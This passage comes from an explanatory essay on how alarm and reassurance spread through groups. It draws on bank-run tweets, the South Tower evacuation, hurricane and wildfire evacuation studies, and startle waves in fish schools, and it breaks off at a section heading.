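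Investors were talking about the bank before the wider public was. Cookson and Schiller, two of the researchers, report that tweets containing its stock ticker jumped at about 9 a.m. Eastern time on 9 March, around two and a half hours before tweets that used its name did. Their study also found that heavy Twitter traffic predicted stock losses hour by hour, especially for banks with riskier balance sheets (cited in Tzur-Ilan, 2023).

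The link with risky balance sheets fits the payoff example. If the bank could sell its loans for $10,000 today, a run would not hurt depositors who stayed. If the loans would bring in only $9,500 even if the bank waited, withdrawing would be right whatever other depositors did. Depositors' expectations of one another matter most for banks between these extremes. Cookson and colleagues found that social media amplified existing weaknesses, so these were not simply runs on healthy banks.

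The evidence that Twitter itself caused withdrawals is weaker. Stock prices reflect the decisions of investors, who may not be depositors, and Twitter exposure did not vary at random across banks. A bank that people discuss a lot online may also have customers who phone and message each other, and the same bad news can prompt both tweets and withdrawals.

### Why reassurance wins in some groups and alarm in others

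The evacuation game, the triclosan conversations and the bank run differ in many ways, and no experiment has varied all the likely causes in a single task. One possible cause is which of other people's actions are visible. In the smoke-filled room, everyone who stayed was in view. On Twitter, depositors have little reason to announce that they are keeping their money in the bank, so alarm is more visible than calm. The main evacuation game hid departures but let anyone press "Safe" for free. When Shirado and colleagues made departures visible, false alarms rose in ring lattices.

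The triclosan conversations consisted entirely of words, yet they preserved alarming statements better than reassuring ones. They are a counterexample to the pattern that the preceding evidence might suggest, in which words favour reassurance and visible actions favour alarm.

People's initial level of alarm explains more of the cases. Players in the evacuation game had experienced no shock and resembled the calm population in the table: "Danger" signals were rare but persuasive. Krishna and colleagues cite research in which as many as 80% of people show an optimism bias, so calm may be the usual starting point. Earlier disasters made players in the repeated games more willing to believe warnings. The participants who readily copied protective behaviour in the 210-person experiment had also faced a shock, and the people who discussed triclosan were already fairly worried about chemicals.

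How much people lose by acting probably matters too. Leaving was expensive in the evacuation game, while people who withdraw a deposit give up little compared with losing it, and people lose nothing by repeating a worrying claim about triclosan. When people have less to lose by acting, more of them should be willing to act without an example to follow. But when Shirado and colleagues lowered the price of leaving, people in networks still tended to stay, so a low price does not seem to be enough to make people act when nothing else has alarmed the group.

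## Real emergencies: the South Tower, hurricanes and wildfires

In laboratory games, experimenters set the danger and control what each player sees. Nobody controls these in a real emergency, so it is much harder to tell whether people reacted to each other or to the danger itself. But field evidence shows what people do when their own lives and homes are at risk, including in one case where the official announcement was disastrously wrong.

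### The South Tower

At 8:46 a.m. on 11 September 2001, a hijacked plane hit the North Tower of the World Trade Center in New York. About 8,500 people were in the South Tower next to it. They could not have known that a second plane would hit their building sixteen and a half minutes later. NIST (2005), the US standards agency that investigated the disaster, reconstructed what they did from interviews, emergency calls and recordings. Its telephone survey included 363 survivors from the South Tower and 440 from the North Tower.

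At 9:00, when many people were already on their way down, a loudspeaker announcement reported a fire in the other tower. According to NIST's reconstruction, the announcement continued: "WTC 2 is secure. Please return to your offices." Two minutes later, another announcement told people they could start to leave if conditions on their floor warranted it. A minute after that, the plane hit floors 78 to 84.

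About 54% of survivors said they got information from the loudspeakers. Since 41% were already outside when the plane hit, nearly everyone still in the building must have heard the first announcement. Officials also contradicted one another. Port Authority police told callers from the South Tower at 8:49 and 8:53 to get out, while a guard in the lobby sent a full elevator back up.

Most people started to leave without waiting for instructions. Between 86% and 91% of survivors had started before the second plane hit, depending on which survey question NIST used. These figures are probably too high for the whole building, because people who delayed on the upper floors mostly died. But even if we assume that none of the roughly 630 people who died in the tower had started to leave, about 80% of the people in it had. NIST also estimates that about three quarters of the people who had been above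 the 78th floor got below the impact zone in time.

The survey asked survivors for a single reason for leaving. These were the most common answers:

| Reason for leaving the South Tower | Share of survivors |
|---|---|
| What they observed of the North Tower | 26% |
| Someone told them to leave | 21% |
| They were afraid or felt in danger | 17% |
| Friends or co-workers were leaving | 11% |
| Their experience of the 1993 bombing | 6% |
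| The second plane hit | 6% |

About a third of survivors therefore left mainly because of what other people said or did, although some of those people may have been officials. More than half gave reasons based on their own observations, fears or memories. Many could see a burning building through the window, which gave them strong private information.

After the announcement told everyone to go back, other people gave some evacuees reasons to keep going. One fire warden told people to ignore it and leave. One survivor said they had lied to others on the stairs to keep them moving down. Another kept walking so as not to hold up the people behind. In a moving crowd, turning back took more effort than going on. But some people did obey the announcement. One took an elevator back to an office on a floor in the 30s and was on the phone, telling their spouse that everything was fine, when the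 plane hit.

Being with other people could also delay evacuation. Some people had left the stairs at the sky lobbies, where people change elevators, and were discussing with co-workers whether to go back up. One of these lobbies was on the 78th floor. Of the people on or above that floor when the plane hit, NIST identified only 18 who got out of the building.

The South Tower evacuation shows that social information can correct a wrong announcement, but not how often it did. Most people had started to leave before the first announcement, so they had nothing to correct until they heard it on the way down. There is also no comparison group of people who decided alone, because hardly anyone in the tower had to.

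Hindsight also affects how we judge the decision to leave the South Tower. At 9:00 the known danger was in the North Tower, and people who went outside risked being hit by falling debris. If no second plane had come, leaving might have been seen as a response to a false alarm.

### Why people check before they leave

Few people left the South Tower immediately, even with the other tower on fire. Half of the survivors from the lowest third of the building took at least four minutes to leave their floor. In the middle third, half took at least five minutes and a quarter took at least ten. The delays were not much shorter in the North Tower, even though a plane had already hit it. The median there was three minutes on most floors.

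Disaster researchers call this period *milling*. People talk to one another, look for more information and try to work out what is happening before they act. In the South Tower, 75% of survivors talked to others before leaving, 57% gathered belongings, 32% searched for other people and 16% talked on the phone. About 18% said they had actively looked for information, and 39% of those did not find it.

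NIST used the survey to model what delayed people's departure. Smoke, noise and other signs of danger were associated with longer delays. They made people more likely to look for information, which led them to spend time preparing to leave, for example by phoning home or packing. Feeling at risk had no direct effect on delay, although in the South Tower it led people to search and prepare more. Similarly, Kinateder and Warren found that perceived risk did not predict who left the laboratory.

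The model accounts for 56% of the variation in delay in the South Tower, which is high for a study of human behaviour. But it relies on survivors' memories and leaves out the people who searched for too long on the upper floors.

Checking a warning before acting on it is often sensible. Suppose a warning convinces a household that there is a 30% chance of a dangerous flood. Leaving costs 20 units, and staying through a flood costs 100. If the household has to decide now, the cost-loss rule favors leaving, which costs 20. If it can first consult someone who is right 90% of the time, and leaves only if that person confirms the danger, its average cost falls to 9.8.

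However, the delay can be dangerous. In this example, checking isn't worthwhile if there is more than a 38% chance that the household will then leave too late to escape a real flood. A household has plenty of time to check when a hurricane is three days away, but not when a wildfire is at the end of the road.

The calculation also holds only if the other person knows more than the warning said. If nobody does, milling can turn into people waiting for one another, as in the smoke-filled room. Milling doesn't by itself show that being with others slows people down, since someone alone in an office would probably also look out of the window and phone home.

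People may care more about who confirms a warning than about how many people do. In The Conversation's *How social networks can save lives when disasters strike*, a disaster researcher recalls ignoring an official call to evacuate and the sight of neighbours leaving. The researcher's family left only after relatives and an acquaintance urged them to go.

### Hurricanes and social ties

Hurricane warnings arrive days in advance, so households have time to consult many people. *Modeling joint evacuation decisions in social networks* (Sadri, Ukkusuri and Gladwin, 2017) covers Hurricane Sandy, which hit the northeastern United States in 2012. It models the evacuation decisions of two people who knew each other together, instead of treating each household separately. Their decisions depended on how often they were in contact, what they talked about and how near they lived to each other.

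If people influence each other, one would expect contact and conversation to matter. Living close together is harder to interpret, because people on the same street face the same flood. The official evacuation order and each home's distance from water also affected decisions.

In *How Social Ties Influence Hurricane Evacuation Behavior*, Metaxa-Kakavouli, Maas and Aldrich (2018) analysed Facebook data on a much larger sample of people, who were in the paths of hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria in 2017. Their final samples total about 919,000 users, although the paper's summary gives more than 1.5 million. They counted a user as an evacuee if the user's average distance from their home city was at least 50 miles between the first call for evacuation and the storm's arrival. By this measure, 8.5% of users evacuated for Harvey, 7.7% for Irma and 7.0% for Maria.

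The researchers compared users within the same city and accounted for age, gender and Facebook activity. They report odds ratios, which are easy to mistake for differences in probability, so the last column of the table converts them, assuming that 8% of people in the lowest category evacuate.

| Highest category compared with lowest | Odds ratio | Share evacuating, if 8% in the lowest category do |
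|---|---|---|
| Number of friends (Harvey and Irma) | About 0.6 | 5% |
| Number of friends of friends (Harvey) | About 2 | 15% |
| Number of friends of friends (Irma) | About 3.5 | 23% |
| Politicians followed (all three storms) | About 1.3 | 10% |

Metaxa-Kakavouli and colleagues suggest that people with many friends nearby feel able to ride out the storm together, while those with wider networks have more places to go and more sources of information. Following politicians may expose people to more official broadcasts.

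The first two measures usually rise together, since people with more friends tend to have more friends of friends. A person in the highest category for both would have about 1.2 times the odds of evacuating for Harvey, and 2.1 times for Irma, compared with someone in the lowest category for both. Having more friends is therefore associated with less evacuation only among people whose wider networks are about the same size.

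Metaxa-Kakavouli and colleagues did not record whether a user's friends evacuated, so their finding that people with certain kinds of networks were more likely to leave does not show that those people followed anyone. Someone with contacts in many places may also have more money, more experience of travel or a spare room to go to. The researchers did not account for income or for how many friends lived outside the danger zone.

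Survey findings on how social networks relate to evacuation are inconsistent. In *The Effects of Social Connections on Evacuation Decision Making during Hurricane Irma*, Collins, Ersing and colleagues found that evacuees had denser and more diverse social networks than people who stayed, but how much people felt they could depend on their contacts made no significant difference. In *Evacuation Decision-Making during Hurricane Matthew*, a study of an earlier storm, Collins, Ersing and Polen found that people with more dependable ties tended to stay, while network density and diversity made no significant difference.

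Results differ even for a single storm. In the Facebook data for Irma, people whose friends mostly knew each other were slightly less likely to evacuate; their odds were about 85% of those for people with looser networks. The survey, however, found that evacuees had denser networks. The two studies measured density differently and sampled different people, so "strong social ties" is too vague to predict who will leave. *Social Capital and Hurricane Warning Response* (2021), which uses a survey of 1,450 residents, also describes earlier findings as inconsistent.

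### When departing neighbours keep a household at home

In the threshold models described earlier, seeing more people act never makes anyone less willing to act. But a household that fears looting may become less willing to evacuate as the street empties. *Increasing Evacuation During Disaster Events* (Kuhlman, Marathe and colleagues, 2020) presents a model in which departing neighbours can make a household either more or less likely to leave.

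The research began with an online survey of 1,212 people in counties that Hurricane Sandy had affected, about nine months after the storm. People who called their neighbours' evacuation decisions "important" to their own had 1.7 times the odds of having evacuated, compared with people who called them unimportant. Those who called concerns about crime such as looting "important" had 0.28 times the odds of having evacuated, compared with people who had no such concerns.

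Neither estimate is precise. The odds were about as high for people who called their neighbours' decisions "very important", but that result was not statistically significant. Two of the three looting results also just miss significance at the 5% level. Home insurance had a much larger association with leaving (odds ratio 6.4).

More importantly, the survey asked how much neighbours' decisions mattered, not what the neighbours did. Someone who stayed because the whole street stayed could call those decisions very important. The answers therefore don't show whether neighbours' decisions encouraged people to leave or to stay.

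To turn the survey into a model, Kuhlman and colleagues gave each household two thresholds. Once the share of neighbours who have left reaches one threshold, the household feels encouraged to leave. Once it reaches the other, the household starts to worry about looting. The researchers took the strength of each effect from the survey but had to assume the thresholds.

Consider a household that calls both its neighbours' decisions and looting "important", and has a 30% chance of leaving within ten days for its own reasons. Suppose it notices its neighbours' departures once 20% have gone, and worries about looting once half have gone. Using the paper's coefficients, and ignoring a small interaction between the two effects, its chances of leaving are as follows:

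| Neighbours who have left | Chance of leaving over ten days | Chance of leaving each day |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20% | 30% | 3.5% |
| 20% to just under 50% | 42% | 5.3% |
| 50% or more | 17% | 1.8% |

The ten-day figures assume that the neighbours' behaviour stays the same throughout. But as more of the street leaves, departures first speed up and then slow down, so earlier departures can eventually slow later ones. Kuhlman, Marathe and colleagues point out in *Natural Disaster Evacuation Modeling* that standard contagion models cannot represent this reversal.

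When neighbours leave, a household has more reason to fear that its own home will be looted if it leaves too, regardless of what those neighbours know about the storm. Each departure can therefore give the remaining households more reason to stay, unlike withdrawals in a bank run, which push others to act.

Kuhlman and colleagues simulated 167,722 households in Virginia Beach over the ten days before a hurricane. Persuading households to leave at the start made little difference until the number persuaded reached about 5,000, or 3% of the total. Households in this model can leave for their own reasons on any day, so a few early departures matter less than they do in Granovetter's crowd.

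Reducing the fear of looting had a larger effect. In the simulation, up to 50% more households evacuated when police visited homes to assure residents that officers would protect their property. But the simulation assumes that the visits reassure people, and in the baseline, households that care about looting worry about it even before any neighbours have left. The 50% is therefore an estimate of how much this fear matters in the model, not evidence that real police visits would have this effect.

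Every simulated hurricane arrives, so the model cannot be used to count needless evacuations. Real evacuations can be expensive. *The Mortality and Economic Impacts of Hurricane Evacuation Orders* (Kaplan, 2026) estimates that US counties with evacuation orders had fewer deaths than similarly affected counties without them, but lower income and employment into the second year after the storm. The benefits of the largest orders far exceeded their costs, but the typical order did not pass Kaplan's cost-benefit test.

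### Wildfires and phone-location data

Wildfires can leave people only hours or minutes to decide whether to evacuate. Researchers increasingly study these evacuations with phone-location data. This avoids relying on people's memories, but a phone located away from home overnight may belong to an evacuee or to someone visiting family.

*Evacuation patterns and socioeconomic stratification in the context of wildfires in Chile* (2024) shows how much a control group can change an estimate of evacuation. Affected people were 27 percentage points more likely to spend the night away from home after the fires began than before. Relative to a control group of people the fires had not affected, the increase was only 12 points, less than half as large. The lower figure could be too low if some people in the control group also left as a precaution.

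The Facebook study of hurricanes had no control group outside the storms' paths, so it probably counted some ordinary travellers as evacuees. People with distant contacts may travel more anyway. The same concern applies to research on the Marshall Fire, which destroyed more than 1,000 homes in Colorado in December 2021. *Social homophily predicts evacuation destination choice and long-term displacement decisions* (2025) used location data from more than 200,000 devices across the state. How much people had moved around before the fire best predicted whether they evacuated, while social similarity between places helped predict where they went.

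That study estimated one night-time location per person per week, which is enough to show who left home and for how long, but not whether one household left ten minutes after its neighbors.

*Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* (2026) examines official evacuation orders during the Palisades and Eaton fires, which burned parts of the Los Angeles area in January 2025. Compliance was lower and delays were longer when orders came late or at night. People may have been asleep or lost confidence in the authorities. Alternatively, those who react quickly may have already left, so a late order reached mostly slower people, as happened at high stated probabilities in the Santa Barbara experiment. In that case, low compliance would not mean that the order had failed.

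It would therefore help to separate people who followed an order from those who left without one. *Estimating wildfire evacuation decision and departure timing using large-scale GPS data* does this for the 2019 Kincade Fire in California. It distinguishes people under an order, people under a warning, people who left on their own initiative, and "shadow evacuees", who leave areas that officials have not told to evacuate. Location data alone cannot show whether shadow evacuees were reacting to a false alarm that spread from neighbouring areas or responding sensibly to smoke they saw themselves.

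PreventionWeb's *When are wildfire evacuations most dangerous* summarises research in which the strongest prompt to leave, whether early or late, was the presence of other vehicles on evacuation routes. People who see cars on the road may conclude that the danger is real, or they may worry about getting stuck in traffic. Both are responses to other people, but only the first involves learning something about the fire.

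These studies measure how individuals and areas respond to fires and evacuation orders. They do not show that one household's departure caused its neighbours to leave, even where whole streets emptied at the same time.

### Influence or shared danger?

Neighbours see the same smoke, receive the same warnings and often have similar incomes, homes and cars, so they may act alike without influencing each other.

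Suppose smoke is visible on half the streets in a town. Each household on those streets has an 80% chance of leaving, and each household on the other streets has a 20% chance. No household pays attention to its neighbours. Across the town, a household has a 68% chance of leaving if its next-door neighbour leaves, compared with 32% if the neighbour stays. A researcher who did not know about the smoke could easily mistake this gap for strong social influence.

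Knowing who left first does not show whether households influenced one another. As a fire moves along a road, the nearest households leave first and the next ones leave later, which looks exactly like a behaviour spreading from house to house. Friends who live far apart may also act alike without influencing each other, because people tend to choose friends who resemble them.

Experiments avoid this by controlling the danger and the information, as Carlson and colleagues did, or by randomly assigning people to networks, as Centola and Shirado did. The most useful field studies hold at least one of these factors constant.

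UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of smartphone data in which Democrats were 10 to 11 percentage points more likely than Republicans to evacuate from a hurricane. Democrats were still much more likely to leave when the two groups lived less than two football fields apart. At that distance, the storm and the official orders are almost the same for everyone, so differences in danger are unlikely to explain the gap. The study suggests that neighbours' influence on each other is too weak to make them all act alike, though it did not measure that influence.

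Control groups like the one in Chile separate evacuation from ordinary travel, but they cannot show whether people left because others did or because they were all in danger, since everyone in the affected group faces the same fire.

Kaplan's method is closer to what a study of influence would need. It relies on an *instrument*, something that affects the outcome only by changing whether a county issues an order. A study of neighbours would need an instrument that makes one household leave without changing the danger the household next door faces or the warnings it receives.

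Fear of looting could also provide a useful test, because it might make a household less likely to leave as its neighbours leave. Shared danger would not easily explain that pattern, since it normally makes neighbours act alike. The Sandy survey could not be used for this test because it did not record what the neighbours did.

Emergency services could run the clearest test by sending an extra phone alert to randomly chosen households in an area already under an evacuation warning. If households that did not get the alert left more often on streets where many others got it, shared danger could not explain the difference. But people might hear about the alert from their neighbours as well as see them leave, so the researchers would also need to ask what people had heard before they left.

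## Startled fish: how animal groups limit false alarms

Researchers would have to make one household leave without changing the danger its neighbours face in order to separate influence from shared danger in a wildfire. This separation occurs naturally in a school of fish, because a fish sometimes bolts when nothing has threatened it. If others bolt a moment later, they are almost certainly responding to the first fish.

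The bolt is a *startle response*, a burst of speed that a pair of giant nerve cells can trigger as a reflex. It lasts about half a second and is easy to recognise on video. A false alarm wastes energy and interrupts feeding, but a fish that ignores a real attack may be eaten. Fish therefore face the same two errors as people in a smoky building, and their false alarms are frequent enough for researchers to study in detail.

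### Which fish set off large waves

Rosenthal, Twomey and colleagues (2015), in *Revealing the hidden networks of interaction in mobile animal groups*, filmed schools of about 150 young golden shiners, a freshwater fish, in a shallow tank. Each fish startled for no apparent reason about once every 3.3 hours, so a school had a spontaneous startle roughly every 80 seconds. They analysed 138 of the resulting escape waves. Some spread widely, at about twice the top speed of any single fish, while others died out quickly.

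To work out which fish could see which, software tracked every fish's position and posture and traced lines of sight from its eyes. The researchers then compared the first fish to respond in each wave with those that did not. Fish were unlikely to respond if something blocked their view of the startled fish, however close it was. Among fish that could see it, the best predictors were the distance *D* to the startled fish and the rank *R* of its apparent size among all the neighbours in view, with 1 for the largest. The fitted formula is

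chance of responding = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.302 + 1.421 ln *D* + 0.126 *R*)).

If *D* is in centimetres, a fish 5 cm away has an 11% chance of responding when the startled fish looks larger than any other neighbour, but a 4% chance when it ranks tenth in apparent size. At 20 cm, the chance is below 2% even when the startled fish looks largest. Rank probably matters because a startled fish that looks smaller competes for attention with many larger-looking neighbours that have not moved.

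Rosenthal and colleagues then simulated how waves continue after the first response. They compared a rule in which each startled neighbour has an independent chance of startling a fish, as in the spread of a disease, with rules in which a fish startles once a certain number or fraction of its visible neighbours have done so. The fractional threshold, the kind Watts used in his network model, fitted best. Neighbours that have not startled therefore make a fish less likely to respond, much as passive confederates made students in the smoke-filled room less likely to act.

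This helps explain why fish near the front and sides of the school were the most influential and the most easily influenced. They see fewer neighbours, so each startled one has a larger effect on them, and those neighbours tend to have strong ties to one another. They also have the best view of the water outside the school, where a predator would appear. Fish in the middle see many neighbours that have not reacted, so waves tend to weaken there.

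The largest waves began with fish whose neighbours had strong ties to one another (high local clustering). Strong ties mostly join nearby fish, so a school resembles a ring lattice more than a random network, and its overlapping ties reinforce an alarm as those in a lattice do. Fish that lay on many of the shortest paths through the network were less likely to set off large waves, although that position would make them good spreaders of a disease.

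All 138 waves were false alarms, so clustering made false alarms worse in the experiment, but it might also reduce misses. Rosenthal and colleagues found no sign that shiners respond differently to a spontaneous startle than to one the researchers provoked with a sudden mechanical disturbance. A true alarm that begins with one fish should therefore spread the same way as a false one.

### Closer together under threat

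Fish schools often react more strongly when predators are around. Each fish might pay more attention to its neighbours' alarms, or the school might change shape so that the same alarms carry further. In *Individual and collective encoding of risk in animal groups* (2019), Sosna, Twomey and colleagues distinguished between these explanations using groups of 40 golden shiners and Schreckstoff, a substance that injured fish release from their skin and that frightens other fish.

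The fish spent an hour in the tank before an automatic sprayer released either Schreckstoff or plain water. Cameras then recorded the group for another half hour. Fish get used to Schreckstoff if no attack follows, so the researchers compared a first exposure in seven groups with a third exposure in six.

| Change after Schreckstoff | First exposure | Third exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest neighbour | 2.0 cm shorter | No significant change |
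| Neighbours in view | 4.5 fewer | No significant change |
| Share of view filled by other fish | 16 percentage points more | No significant change |
| Number of startle waves | More | More |
| Average size of a wave | 0.95 fish larger | No significant change |

Individual fish became more nervous, since they started more waves after both exposures, but the waves grew larger only when the fish also moved closer together. The distance and apparent size of a startled fish predicted the first response equally well before and after the first exposure, and adding the time of exposure to the statistical model did not significantly improve its predictions. When Sosna and colleagues simulated changes in responsiveness and spacing separately, only the change in spacing produced the larger waves.

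Moving closer together strengthens the ties between neighbouring fish and blocks their view of more distant ones. Each fish then has fewer ties, so each tie has more influence. If a fish that used to see 20 neighbours now sees 15 or 16, one startled neighbour makes up more than 6% of them instead of 5%.

The evidence that individual responsiveness stayed exactly the same is weaker, because the comparison of first responders used 46 waves before Schreckstoff and 108 after it, and could miss a small change. The researchers also did not control the spacing, so the evidence for its effect on wave size comes partly from their model.

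### One startle leading to another

Suppose each startled fish directly startles *b* others on average. In a large school, the first fish startles *b* more, those startle *b*² more, and so on. As long as *b* is below 1, the expected size of the whole wave is

1 + *b* + *b*² + *b*³ + … = 1/(1 − *b*).

The average wave contains two fish if *b* is 0.5 and ten if *b* is 0.9. Most waves are smaller than average because many first startles trigger no others and a few large waves raise the mean.

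The same figures show how much more often a fish startles in a school than it would alone, because it also joins other fish's false alarms. A fish that would startle once every 3.3 hours by itself startles twice as often in a school with *b* at 0.5. With *b* at 0.9, it startles ten times as often, or about once every 20 minutes.

The *critical point* is where *b* equals 1 and each startle triggers one more on average. Below it, waves die out after reaching a small part of a large school, while above it a single startle can spread through almost the whole school. Some physicists and biologists have suggested that animal groups benefit from being close to this point, because their response there depends most strongly on how many animals react first. A second initial startle adds two fish to the expected wave when *b* is 0.5, and ten when *b* is 0.9. Far above the critical point, the whole school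 flees whether one fish or two startle first.

In *Subcritical escape waves in schooling fish* (2021), Poel, Daniels and colleagues used data from the Schreckstoff experiment to estimate how close real schools come. Starting from the recorded positions of the 40 fish, they moved the fish closer together or further apart on a computer, recalculated who could see whom, and simulated waves that began with one or two startled fish.

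The typical distance to the nearest neighbour was 1.23 body lengths before Schreckstoff and 0.68 after it. Sensitivity peaked at about 0.3 to 0.4 body lengths, roughly as close as fish can get without overlapping. At the real spacing, a second startled fish enlarged the wave by an average of 3.5% of the school before Schreckstoff and 5.8% after it, or 1.4 and 2.3 fish including itself. At the spacing where sensitivity peaked, it would have added about eight fish. If the formula for large schools held for 40 fish, the averages of 1.4 and 2.3 would correspond to a *b* of roughly 0.3 in calm conditions and 0.6 under perceived threat. When the fish sensed danger, the schools moved towards the critical point but stayed well below it.

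### Why schools might stay below the critical point

The best distance from the critical point depends on the costs of the two errors. A simplified version of the calculation by Poel and colleagues assumes that in a school of 40, a harmless disturbance startles one fish and a predator startles four. If waves do not overlap, the results are as follows:

| Others each startled fish sets off (*b*) | False alarms: share fleeing a harmless disturbance | Misses: share not fleeing a predator |
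|---|---|---|
| 0 (no social information) | 2.5% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 12.5% | 50% |

Each extra percentage point of false alarms prevents four percentage points of misses. Letting alarms spread further is worthwhile here if what Poel and colleagues call the relative noise cost, *r*, is below 4. They define *r* as the number of harmless disturbances per predator, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm as a fraction of the harm of a miss. If a miss is 200 times as harmful as a false alarm, fish should let alarms spread when there are 100 harmless disturbances per predator (*r* = 0.5) and damp them when there are 1,000 (*r* = 5).

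The full simulation also models how spacing affects what each fish can see. In a loose school, more fish have a clear view of an approaching predator, so they have better private information. In a tight school, neighbours block each fish's view but influence it more. When false alarms were relatively harmful, fish did best about two body lengths apart. When misses were relatively harmful, they did best near the critical point or beyond it. The critical point was best only for intermediate values of *r*.

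This is a plausible reason for the spacing of real schools, but the predator and the penalties are hypothetical. The fish had grown up in captivity, and every wave in the data began with a false alarm. A real predator stays in view for a while and may startle more fish directly, so the waves it sets off could be larger.

Other researchers have found signs that schools operate closer to the critical point. In *Signatures of criticality in turning avalanches of schooling fish* (2023), Puy, Gimeno and colleagues recorded black neon tetras in groups of 8 to 50 and measured sequences of sharp turns. Over a wide range of sizes, sequences ten times as large were about 90 times as rare, with no typical size. Systems near a critical point show this pattern, and the review *Statistical Physics of Fish Collective Motion* (2026) treats it as compelling evidence of critical dynamics.

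Both findings could be correct, because the two experiments measured different behaviours. A fish probably loses less by turning while swimming than by escaping, so a school could be sensitive to turns while limiting the spread of startles. Puy and colleagues' method also counts all turns without a pause between them as one sequence, even if the fish turned independently, and the tank walls helped produce the largest sequences. They describe their result as a necessary condition for criticality, so it does not establish that the schools were at a critical point.

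Schools that damp a single startle can still respond to a real attack. *Initiation and spread of escape waves within animal groups* (2014) describes experiments in which a simulated attack alarmed a small percentage of the fish, and the resulting wave usually crossed the entire school. *The case against efficiency*, an article about social media, similarly reports that false alarms in fish rarely spread beyond a few individuals, while true alarms can recruit whole schools. If shiners cannot tell a true startle from a false one, the difference in spread probably comes from how many fish react first. But fish in a simulated attack may also see or hear the stimulus themselves, so the size of those waves may not be a purely social effect.

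### Turning down the response to frequent alarms

Wild fish face far more distractions than fish in a laboratory tank. For *Wild animals suppress the spread of socially transmitted misinformation* (2023), Fahimipour, Gil and colleagues filmed mixed groups of fish feeding on reefs around Mo'orea in French Polynesia. They recorded 42 escape events with no predator present, an average of one every 7.7 minutes. The first fish was often fleeing an aggressive neighbour, which was a sensible reaction, but any others that fled had usually not been threatened, so their escapes were false alarms.

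Usually only the first fish fled. Waves of flight were no larger in dense groups than in sparse ones, even though the amount of movement fish saw varied more than tenfold. Models in which fish add up or average their neighbours' movements could not predict which fish would flee. A model in which recent movement makes a fish less sensitive to new movement predicted this much better.

In this model, the fish divides the movement it sees now, *M*, by a constant γ plus its memory of recent movement, *m*. It flees with probability

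*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*D*)), where *D* = *D*₀ + *M*/(γ + *m*).

*D*₀ sets the fish's starting reluctance to flee. As an invented example, let *D*₀ be −4, γ be 1 and *M* be 3. If nothing has moved much recently, *m* is 0 and the fish has a 27% chance of fleeing at that moment. If its neighbours have been darting about and *m* has risen to 5, the fish has only a 3% chance of fleeing from the same movement. The memory fades, so the fish becomes sensitive again once its neighbours calm down.

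A fractional threshold also dampens alarms in a crowd, but it doesn't adjust in response to earlier alarms. When Fahimipour and colleagues simulated groups in which false alarms became increasingly frequent, fish with a fractional threshold ended up joining almost every one, while fish that adjusted their sensitivity rarely joined, however frequent the alarms were.

That comparison comes from simulation. The researchers did not expose wild fish to more false alarms and watch them adapt, and they inferred the rule from only 42 events. They also recorded no predator attacks, so the study cannot show how many attacks the fish would miss at the lower sensitivity. The rule applies to all movement, so a series of true alarms would also dull a fish's response.

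Damping may still be worth that risk. *A brief natural history of misinformation* (Kong, Gallart and colleagues, 2025) reviews cases of animals and other organisms passing on false information and finds them widespread. Andrew Hein, who worked on both studies, told The New York Times (2025) that an overly nervous fish could miss all its meals, not just one. Biologists, however, have often treated a needless escape as a minor loss of feeding time.

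### When the network moves

The shiner models treat the network as fixed during a wave, which is reasonable if the wave ends before the fish have moved far. Wu, Zheng and Romanczuk (2024), in *Escape cascades as a behavioral contagion process with adaptive network dynamics*, simulated 40 fish whose network ties change as they flee. A fish that darted towards the middle of the school came close to many others and alarmed more of them than one that darted outwards.

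Faster escapes usually produced smaller waves, because fleeing fish spent less time near each neighbour and soon left the group. Waves usually spread further when fish fled in different directions, because some then met neighbours that had not yet reacted. These results resemble those of the evacuation model in which people on a fast, narrow route passed fewer people who needed the warning.

Two modelling choices limit how far the results apply to real schools. Wu and colleagues set the fish's thresholds at the critical point, where small changes have the largest effects, although the shiner data suggest that real schools stay below it. Their simulated fish also add up alarms without dividing by the number of visible neighbours, so still neighbours do not weaken a fish's response, whereas they do in the rule that best fitted the shiners.

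### Stillness as useful evidence

*Social Discounting Enables Fast and Reliable Collective Escape* (Kilpatrick, 2026) shows how a still neighbour can help a group, whereas in the human examples it was mostly a source of false reassurance. In the paper's model, each animal gathers noisy evidence about a possible threat and flees when the evidence reaches a threshold θ. A lone animal takes an average time of θ, in the model's units, to flee a real threat and flees a harmless disturbance with probability *e*^−θ. If θ is 2, the false-alarm rate is 14%. Doubling θ cuts the rate to 2% but also doubles the average time needed to escape.

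In a group, each neighbour's flight adds to the evidence of danger. If animals react only to flights, one mistake can set off the rest, so they need a higher threshold for fleeing to limit false alarms. They can keep the threshold lower if they also treat stillness as evidence of safety. The rate at which a still group lowers an animal's belief in danger is α. At 0, the animal ignores stillness, and at 1, stillness exactly cancels the animal's own evidence of a real threat. To hold the group's false-alarm rate steady, the threshold must grow with log *K*/(1 + α), where *K* is the number of neighbours an animal watches, so an α close to 1 roughly halves the increase compared with ignoring stillness.

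The model's waves therefore stay far below the critical point when there is no threat and rise above it when there is one. In earlier models, *b* depended only on the network and on how responsive the animals were. In this model it also depends on whether the threat is real, because in a real attack most neighbours already have their own evidence of danger and need little more to react.

Kilpatrick fitted the model to field data on wild sulphur mollies, small fish that birds hunt from above. Larger shoals distinguished attacks from harmless disturbances faster and more accurately, so being in a group seems to have reduced both kinds of error. The best estimate of α was 0.95, which is close to the limit of 1 and higher than a perfectly rational fish would use with any number of neighbours it could plausibly watch. At 0.95, a fish in real danger whose neighbours all stay still gathers evidence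 at only a twentieth of its normal rate. It escapes in time mainly because another fish is likely to reach its threshold first. If α stayed above 1, the fish would keep losing confidence that the danger was real, as the students in the smoke-filled room may have done.

The advantage depends on group size. In pairs, counting stillness as evidence barely improved the balance between speed and accuracy. It also depends on the fish making partly independent judgments. The model gives each fish its own random errors, but a harmless bird casts the same shadow over the whole shoal and could fool many fish at once. Nobody has measured α directly. The estimate comes from how often shoals responded to attacks and to harmless disturbances.

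An experiment with guppies offers more direct evidence that fish process their neighbours' alarms separately from their own observations. *Social transmission of fear is disrupted by pharmaceutical pollution* (Manera, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that guppies exposed to amitriptyline, an antidepressant that pollutes some waters, responded less to frightened neighbours but reacted normally to threats they detected themselves. Pollution could thus deprive a group of social information even when each fish can still detect threats on its own.

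### What carries over to people

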